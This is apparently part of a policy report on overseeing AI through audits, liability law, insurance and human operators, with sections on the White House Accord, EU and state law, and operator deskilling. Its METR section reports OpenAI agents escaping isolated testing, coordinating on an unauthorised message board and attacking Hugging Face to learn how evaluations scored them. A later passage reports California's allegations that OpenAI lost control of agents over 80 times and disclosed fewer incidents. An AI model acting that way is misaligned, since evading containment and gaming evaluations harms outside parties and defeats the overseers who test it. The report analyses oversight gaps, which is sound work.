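Payment can distort each of these steps. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for about half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced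 their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much was due to payment alone. It does show that auditors may report quite different results when the company they audit doesn't choose them and others check their work.

An auditor hired by an AI company may lose her client by giving it a bad report, whereas Underwriters Laboratories had the backing of insurers who wanted honest results.

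### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose place SpaceX takes in later announcements. The text runs to two pages, including the signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through it almost clause by clause. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

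- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure somebody fixes any problems;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

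The outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides what was intended. A developer whose controls were weak by design could pass, as long as they worked as planned. If the hospital's only rule were that the manager must approve the timetable by eight o'clock, an auditor would find that the control was working on the morning she approved forty dangerous delays. Financial auditors avoid this problem because they check a company's accounts against standards that the company didn't write.

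The Accord gave no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
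| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards she is supposed to check. An auditor who arrives early can object to a standard that nobody could test, but if she helps write it, she will later be judging her own work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish. All six companies could meet every deadline before an auditor had tested any controls.

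The auditor's job also seems to have changed between September and December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who monitored models, rather than assessing the people who monitor them, would become one of the company's controls, and someone else would have to audit that work.

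### Who counts as independent

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both comply even if their audits differed completely in quality. She gives the example of a firm that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so stricter qualifications might bring her business, but her objection holds because the Accord does leave these matters out.

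Loose rules can also drive careful auditors out of the market. Suppose a thorough audit costs $3 million and a superficial one $200,000, and either lets a developer announce that it has kept its promise. A developer that wants only the announcement will buy the superficial audit. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another professional auditor, argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

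Expertise alone may not make people trust an evaluator. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing risks from AI. An evaluator with no financial interest in the company it evaluates might still be accused of deciding in advance that AI is dangerous.

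Published standards could help with part of this. Desai mentions a joint scheme from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established audit of how a firm protects data, with technical tests of AI agents that auditors repeat every quarter. Quarterly tests are much better than a single inspection, but a faulty update could still do harm for up to three months before the next test.

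### A promise that is only "morally binding"

The companies face no stated penalty for breaking the Accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force. The commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that announced an audit and never commissioned one might face action. But that threat would do little to make a real audit more demanding.

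Voluntary rules can be a useful beginning. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards the document as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, and the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The National Electrical Code gained its force later, through contracts and local laws. A hospital chain or a government department could give AI audits similar force by refusing to buy from a developer without one. But the code told electricians what safe wiring was, while a buyer who wrote the Accord into a contract would mostly be requiring the developer to meet its own standards.

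Separately, according to Newsday, an executive order of June 2026 lets the federal government itself examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Outsiders have had trouble judging this process, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked the president in September to publish the framework behind it. A confidential review may well find dangerous faults, and officials have good reasons to keep some of those secret. But if the criteria are also secret, outsiders can't tell how rigorous the review is.

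### What European and state law add

The European Union's AI Act gives some outside assessors much stronger powers. Before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the law's requirements. For some systems, an independent organisation called a notified body must do the assessment. It can examine the training and test data and, if other methods prove insufficient, the model itself. It can also refuse a certificate, or later suspend or withdraw one. Certificates last for four or five years at most, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

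These powers are limited, because providers of most high-risk systems on the Act's main list, including those used for hiring, may assess themselves. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products such as medical devices, many of which already needed an outside assessment. The Act originally set deadlines of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Assessors under the Accord also lacked something to assess against, but Europe chose to delay the assessments.

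The European Commission can check general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code. It has been able to fine the developers of these models since August 2026.

California and New York rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also explain how far they use outside assessors, but they don't have to use any. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the Accord's first deadline, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

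| Arrangement | Must an outsider check? | Outsider's right of access | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Yes, one the company hires | None stated | None |
| EU, high-risk systems | For some systems | Data, and the model if necessary | No certificate, so no sale |
| EU, general-purpose models | If the Commission decides to | Can include source code | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
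| California SB 53 | No | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American companies have accepted an outside auditor who has no legal powers, while the two states have such powers but don't require an auditor. State officials could, for example, treat a false public statement about an audit as a violation, but they would first have to learn that it was false. A law that required an outside auditor and gave officials legal powers would be stronger than either arrangement.

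### What happened when a city made audits compulsory

In July 2023, New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which makes audits compulsory for employers who use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias within the year before its use. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

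impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.7. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But New York City's Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer could publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool. The city relied on public embarrassment and older discrimination laws to deter employers from using biased tools.

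Few employers published anything under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. Employers whose audits would show large disparities between groups also have the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't apply.

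The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also called the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of their test calls didn't reach the right department. That was a serious failing because the city relied largely on complaints. Few applicants would know that a tool had rejected them, which also limited complaints.

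Local Law 144 had several things the Accord lacks, including a legal duty, a prescribed calculation and fines, but it still produced few visible audits. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law failed to define clearly which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Two years later, Desai says the Accord also fails to define clearly who counts as an independent auditor.

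### What METR could find out about OpenAI's agents

Outside investigators can learn a lot when a company gives them enough information. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a brief investigation of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them, more than stealing the answers.

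To reach conclusions like these, an investigator needs records of what the agents did and wrote while they worked, because questioning the finished product isn't enough. For agents inside a company's own evaluation, she depends largely on the company to supply those records. California's law wouldn't have entitled METR to see them. This access is closer to what an accident investigator needs than to what the hospital's auditor gets from a sample of referrals.

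Some of METR's conclusions are stronger than others. An investigator can count the agents on a message board if the records are complete, but motive is harder to establish because an AI system's account of its own reasoning can be unreliable. METR was also investigating a known incident, so it had a guide to where to search that an auditor who arrives before anything has gone wrong would lack. METR could publish what it found, but it couldn't order OpenAI to change anything.

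An audit before the attack might have helped. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months earlier. An auditor with the right to interview employees and report to the board could have passed those concerns on without testing a model. The Accord's board committee would give an auditor somebody to report to, but the auditor's freedom to speak to staff will depend on the contract with the company.

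### Auditors who depend on AI themselves

AI can do some of an auditor's work, such as reading every transaction or log entry where a person would sample a few hundred. Financial auditors have begun to use AI in this work. KPMG, one of the four largest accountancy firms, has run a trial AI audit of a listed company.

In June 2025 Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including those that use AI. It found that the firms didn't formally monitor how the tools affected the quality of their audits, so a firm might not know whether it was catching more errors than before or fewer.

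An Australian case shows how AI can damage an assurance report. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a review of an automated system that penalised people on welfare benefits. The report cited work that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, and Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI model. The client had paid for an independent check, but it was an unpaid university researcher who spotted the mistakes. This was one report, and human consultants make errors too.

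AI also complicates auditor independence, a subject on which the UK regulator issued guidance in November 2026. The usual concern is that an auditor has an improper financial interest in her client. An auditor of OpenAI with no such interest who used an OpenAI model to read the company's logs would still be relying on her client's product to find fault with her client.

An audit's reliability depends on the checkers' errors as well as their loyalties. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI checker each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But if the AI checker has the same blind spots as the system under audit, and the reviewer accepts whatever it reports, the audit will still miss at least 20 per cent, and the second check will add nothing. The audit firm could reduce this risk by using a model from another developer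 and by having people recheck a random sample without seeing the AI's answer, though rechecking works only while the firm employs people who can do the audit by hand.

### What would show that audits bind

If a developer delayed a release, withdrew a model or paid for an expensive repair because an auditor told it to, that would be good evidence that auditors have power. The number of audits is weak evidence because companies can buy superficial ones, and a run of clean reports could mean either that the controls are good or that the auditors are lenient. If no developer makes such a change over several years in which incidents continue, the audits probably don't constrain anyone. What happens to auditors who deliver bad news, including whether their clients hire them again, would be equally informative.

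Regulators could test auditors directly by repeating a random selection of their audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat and the comptroller did in New York. Or a developer could plant 20 faults in a test copy of its system without telling the auditor where they are. An auditor who found 12 would have missed 40 per cent. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the true miss rate could be higher. But threat modellers would have an estimate of the share that oversight misses, which the models discussed earlier had to assume.

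The Accord will provide some early evidence in the first months of 2027. If the companies publish the minimum standards, those will show whether an auditor could ever fail a company for breaking them. The auditor's contract will matter just as much, especially whether it lets her choose what to test, see records the company would rather withhold, and publish an unfavourable finding without the company's permission.

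## Whether liability and insurance reach those who can prevent harm

An auditor who finds a dangerous fault may have no power to make the developer fix it. The threat of a lawsuit can give the developer a reason to fix it, and an insurer that expects to pay the damages can require the repair. But these pressures reduce harm only if they fall on someone who can prevent it and has enough to lose.

### Why a lawsuit deters only those who can pay

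A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even if it was careful. In theory, either rule leads a rational firm to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Strict liability also gives the firm a reason to run fewer risky systems, because the firm must pay even for accidents that care can't prevent. Victims also don't have to prove what a careful AI developer would have done, which is hard while the industry has no agreed standards.

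Strict liability and negligence can both fail to deter a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It is worth taking, because it prevents an expected $5 million in losses a year (0.005 × $1 billion). But a firm with only $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, whatever the court awards. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the firm only $0.5 million a year (0.005 × $100 million), so the firm skips it. Under negligence, taking the precaution would free the firm from liability altogether, but that saves only $1 million a year (0.01 × $100 million), which is still less than the precaution costs.

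A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. If a $2 million precaution lowers the probability of an accident by 0.5 percentage points, a strictly liable firm needs at least $400 million at stake before the precaution pays for itself ($2 million ÷ 0.005). Larger damages awards would not give a firm with less than that to lose a financial reason to take the precaution.

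### What Europe's new product law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly counts software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service from that date.

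If the hospital in the earlier example were in the EU, a patient whose tumour grew during the delay could sue the software maker directly. Once she had presented a plausible case, the maker would have to disclose relevant evidence. If it refused, the court would presume that the software was defective. Even after disclosure, technical complexity might make it excessively difficult to prove that the software was defective or that the defect harmed her. The court would then have to presume whichever she had shown to be likely, but the maker could rebut that presumption.

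If the maker controlled a later update, it couldn't defend itself by arguing that the software was sound before that update. The manager's approval of the timetable wouldn't reduce what the maker owed the patient either. The directive therefore puts the cost on the company that could have tested the update, not only on a hospital that can't inspect the code.

But the directive leaves several gaps. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A manufacturer also isn't liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service, so the directive might not cover an experimental model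 that escapes from a test.

The directive also doesn't solve the problem of firms that can't pay. It forbids contracts and national laws that limit what a manufacturer owes a victim, but it doesn't require anyone to buy insurance. Member states may choose to set up schemes to compensate the victims of insolvent firms.

Some countries will be late to adopt the EU directive. Germany published its new law on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), but by 4 December Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament. An EU directive doesn't generally bind private companies until a country adopts it, so Austrian patients may have to rely on older law for a while.

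In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for people who sue under national negligence rules. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused the system's output. This would have helped people sue over harms that product law doesn't cover, such as when a hiring tool unfairly rejects an applicant. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want such rules back, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough.

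### American cases: rulings, settlements and allegations

American law is developing case by case, and much of the news concerns claims no court has decided. The leading chatbot ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, came in May 2025. A mother had sued after her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. A federal judge in Florida allowed her to pursue product liability claims about defects in the app's design, rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let claims proceed against Google, which had allegedly contributed to the technology. The judge did not decide whether the app was defective, and no jury will, because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

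*Benavides v. Tesla* reached a jury in August 2025. The case arose from a 2019 crash in Florida, when a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, reached down for his phone. The car ran through a junction and hit two people beside a parked vehicle, killing one. The jury found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The manufacturer had to pay even though a distracted driver was mostly to blame, which is what Nader had wanted in the 1960s.

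California's suit against OpenAI so far consists of allegations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

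OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. It wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation by both, the penalty would be $5 billion.

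A court order could matter more than the fine, because it would apply directly to how OpenAI tests its models. The suit also addresses harm that Europe's product directive may not cover, since the victim was a company and the models were experimental. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

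The Florida Attorney General has sued to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm from ChatGPT. The suit's ten counts include negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Personal liability matters most when a company is close to bankruptcy, because its chief executive may still have his own money to lose. No court has ruled on whether Altman is liable.

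### When an insurer acts as a regulator

Insurance can weaken deterrence as well as strengthen it. A firm whose insurer will pay for accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem known as moral hazard. But because the insurer pays, it has its own reason to prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the carelessness that their cover encourages.

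An insurer has several ways to influence the hospital in the earlier example. It could charge less if the hospital tested every update on old referrals before using it, or make such tests a condition of cover. It could send an inspector, or make the hospital bear the first part of any loss. If the hospital broke the conditions, the insurer could refuse to pay. It could also exclude AI from the policy.

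The earlier figures show which arrangements would change a firm's decision about the $2 million precaution. The premiums here cover only expected losses, not the insurer's costs or profit.

| Firm's position under strict liability | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can lose $1 billion, uninsured | $5 million | Yes |
| Can lose $100 million, uninsured | $0.5 million | No |
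| $1 billion of cover, same premium for everyone | Nothing | No |
| $1 billion of cover, premium depends on the precaution | $5 million | Yes |
| Can lose $100 million, plus $100 million of cover, premium depends on the precaution | $1 million | No |

Insurance solves the problem only when the insurer can check the precaution and the cover is large enough. With these figures, the firm's assets and cover must total at least $400 million. Yet a firm with $100 million to lose wouldn't choose to buy that much cover. Without the precaution, full cover, for example, would cost it $10 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. A law would have to require the cover, and requiring only $100 million would not change the firm's decision.

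Trout reaches a similar conclusion about the companies that build the most advanced AI. He expects insurers to add little for small risks and for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, because customers can stop buying a bad product. Insurers could add more for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He proposes compulsory insurance limited to catastrophic risks and designed to encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that it alone owns.

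Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the firm behind the quarterly tests of AI agents, although he reports that it did not fund the research. He also cites opposing evidence that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate, and encouraged policyholders to treat requirements as a formality or hide information that might help someone sue them.

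### Why AI is hard to insure

An insurer normally starts with limited cover and expands it as it gathers claims data. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, doubt that this will work for AI agents. They report that the length of the tasks agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months, so claims data soon come from systems few people still use. They suggest pricing policies partly on how an agent performs in tests, much as early electrical insurers relied on laboratory tests of fittings.

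Shared software also makes losses harder to insure, because many customers can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, it can expect to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the hospitals run the same software and fail together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. It must hold far more capital, and it would learn little about the risk from a decade without losses. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80 per cent of deployments.

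The blueprint therefore advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses they can't insure, such as those from a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. This is prudent for insurers, but it limits how far insurance can regulate AI. If a fault in the model delayed patients at sixty hospitals, the hospitals' insurers wouldn't pay, so those insurers would have no reason to press the developer to fix it. The developer would need its own policy for such losses, which is one reason the blueprint suggests a mutual insurer for the leading developers.

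The blueprint was written by a group that includes employees of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, many of whom stand to gain from a larger insurance market. Its proposals also need many competitors to cooperate. It predicts that firms will be able to buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, but only if insurers first build shared databases and standards.

### What insurers are doing now

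Most of the AI risk that insurers carry is in older policies that neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. An insurer may owe money for an AI accident it never priced, and a customer may have to go to court to find out whether the policy covers it. In *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, Rosanes (September 2026) described a market with no clear standard. Trout and colleagues reported that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only a fifth of businesses reported mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

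Insurers have begun to remove the uncertainty by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, has a generative AI exclusion that is already on thousands of commercial general liability (CGL) policies, which cover businesses against claims from outsiders they injure (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 exclusion records in force and no replacement cover on sale from ordinary state-licensed insurers. Some insurers do offer policies that expressly cover AI, but their terms vary.

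An AI exclusion can improve safety when a hospital has large assets and knows it has lost its cover, because it must bear the next loss itself and so has more reason to test updates. If the hospital can't pay, the exclusion leaves patients uncompensated and removes the insurer, the one outsider who might have inspected the system. A hospital that hasn't noticed the exclusion will carry on as before. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI, argues in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they write it in, and that many companies don't know they have lost cover.

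### The nuclear precedent

Reactor accidents could also cause losses too large for any operator or insurer to bear. In the 1950s, American insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy the $60 million of cover that private insurers offered. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped total liability at $560 million.

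Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with a pool funded by the operators. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must pay up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Congress has committed to consider further help if the damage exceeds that total. Many other countries make the operator alone strictly liable, so victims don't have to work out whether the operator or one of its suppliers was at fault. The American scheme has a similar effect because the operator's insurance covers whoever is liable.

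Critics regard the cap as a subsidy for risk. A rich operator protected by a $100 million cap would skip the same precaution as a firm with only $100 million to lose. Estimates of the annual subsidy per reactor vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, put it at about $22 million under the rules then in force. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and arrived at about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000. The estimates depend on the chance of an accident worse than any the country has had, which nobody can measure well.

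Removing the cap wouldn't necessarily make operators more careful. Japan sets no limit on an operator's liability, yet the owner of the Fukushima plant had not protected it against the 2011 tsunami and needed a government rescue to compensate the victims.

Defenders of the American system argue that the shared pool improves safety because each operator may have to pay for another's accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry founded an institute that inspects and rates plants, and the operators' mutual insurer considers those ratings when setting premiums. But an operator contributes to the pool on the same terms whoever has the accident, so the pool gives it more reason to watch other operators than to improve its own plant. The federal nuclear regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, which makes it difficult to credit insurers with later improvements.

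A nuclear operator also has a strong reason for care apart from liability, because an accident can destroy its own plant. Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in liability payments, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion. An AI system that harms outsiders may go on earning money for its developer, so liability would have to provide more of the incentive for care.

An AI developer might refuse to show its failures to a mutual insurer that its rivals partly owned. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, whereas American electricity companies mostly had separate territories when they began inspecting one another. The EU would also have to amend its new directive before any member state could cap developers' liability to injured people.

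### Claims data that could settle the argument

A fall in AI claims wouldn't prove that insurance had made AI safer, because insurers may have reduced their coverage. Suppose insurers receive 100 claims on 10,000 policies that cover AI. They then exclude AI from half of those policies, and the next year they receive 60 claims on the remaining 5,000. Claims have fallen by 40 per cent, but the rate per policy has risen from 1 to 1.2 per cent. To judge whether insurance had made AI safer, researchers would need to know how many systems each policy covered, how heavily people used them, what safeguards were in place, and how much harm occurred, including harm for which nobody claimed.

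Even with those figures, insured firms might have fewer accidents because insurers had turned the dangerous ones away. An insurer could test whether its inspections reduce harm by choosing at random which policyholders to inspect, then comparing how many patients or customers were harmed in each group. If the inspected firms did no better, inspection would be adding cost without improving safety. Researchers could measure the effect of insurance itself by comparing similar firms before and after it became compulsory for them, provided that the requirement started at different times in different places.

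Medicine has a precedent for sharing the records. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists pooled information from malpractice claims and used it to improve their practice. They credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply. The EU's directive will add a public database of final judgments from national appeal and supreme courts, but it will leave out most settlements. The Commission must also report by December 2030 on whether product liability insurance is available.

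Claims will provide enough evidence to settle the argument about frequent, moderate harms long before they do so for catastrophes, which may produce no claims until one happens. For catastrophes, insurers would need records of near misses, including experiments in which developers lost control of an agent but nobody was hurt. If California's figures are right, about two thirds of OpenAI's incidents were missing from its public disclosures.

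## What becomes of the human operator

An operator such as the hospital manager can act while a failure is still happening, which auditors, courts and insurers seldom can. As AI takes over more of the work, both her job and the skills it requires change.

### From doing the work to handling exceptions

At first a hospital's booking manager and her clerks draw up the timetable themselves, so they know why each patient has a particular slot. When the hospital buys an AI system to do this, she approves every booking before it takes effect. Later the system books patients by itself while she monitors it, perhaps alongside the systems for beds and staff rotas. Eventually she deals only with the cases the system can't settle and never sees the rest.

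The volume of decisions alone would force most of these changes. If each check takes ten seconds, one person can check 1,000 bookings in 2.8 hours. Checking 100,000 takes 278 hours, a full day's work for 35 people. A hospital group making that many decisions a day would have to hire those people, check only a sample, or let software do the checking.

A random check, like the auditor's sample of referrals, can easily miss a particular fault. If a fault has affected 40 of the 100,000 decisions and reviewers check 1,000, they have about a 33 per cent chance of seeing an affected decision (1 − 0.99^40). Software can check all 100,000, but then the manager depends on the checking software as well as the scheduler.

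### Why automation makes emergencies harder

Designers tend to automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this takes away the practice operators need to handle those emergencies. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Operators lose skills they do not use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct her own mistakes as well as the original fault. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency does not have that time.

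People can't reliably supervise a machine just by watching it. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator can't check each decision as it happens. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, as the hospital's faulty timetable did.

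These problems may take years to appear, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still have those skills. The hospital could seem well protected until the manager retires and someone who has never drawn up a timetable takes her place.

Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. She also observed that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. A hospital looking for savings would be tempted to spend the least on training for those systems.

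### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

Colonoscopy has provided some of the few direct tests of whether professionals lose skill after using AI. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared the doctors' unaided work in the three months before the AI was introduced with their unaided work in the three months after.

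Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, working without it, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Something else could have caused the fall, because the study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived. Either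 the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or the later patients and working conditions were different.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured skill by the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

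| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
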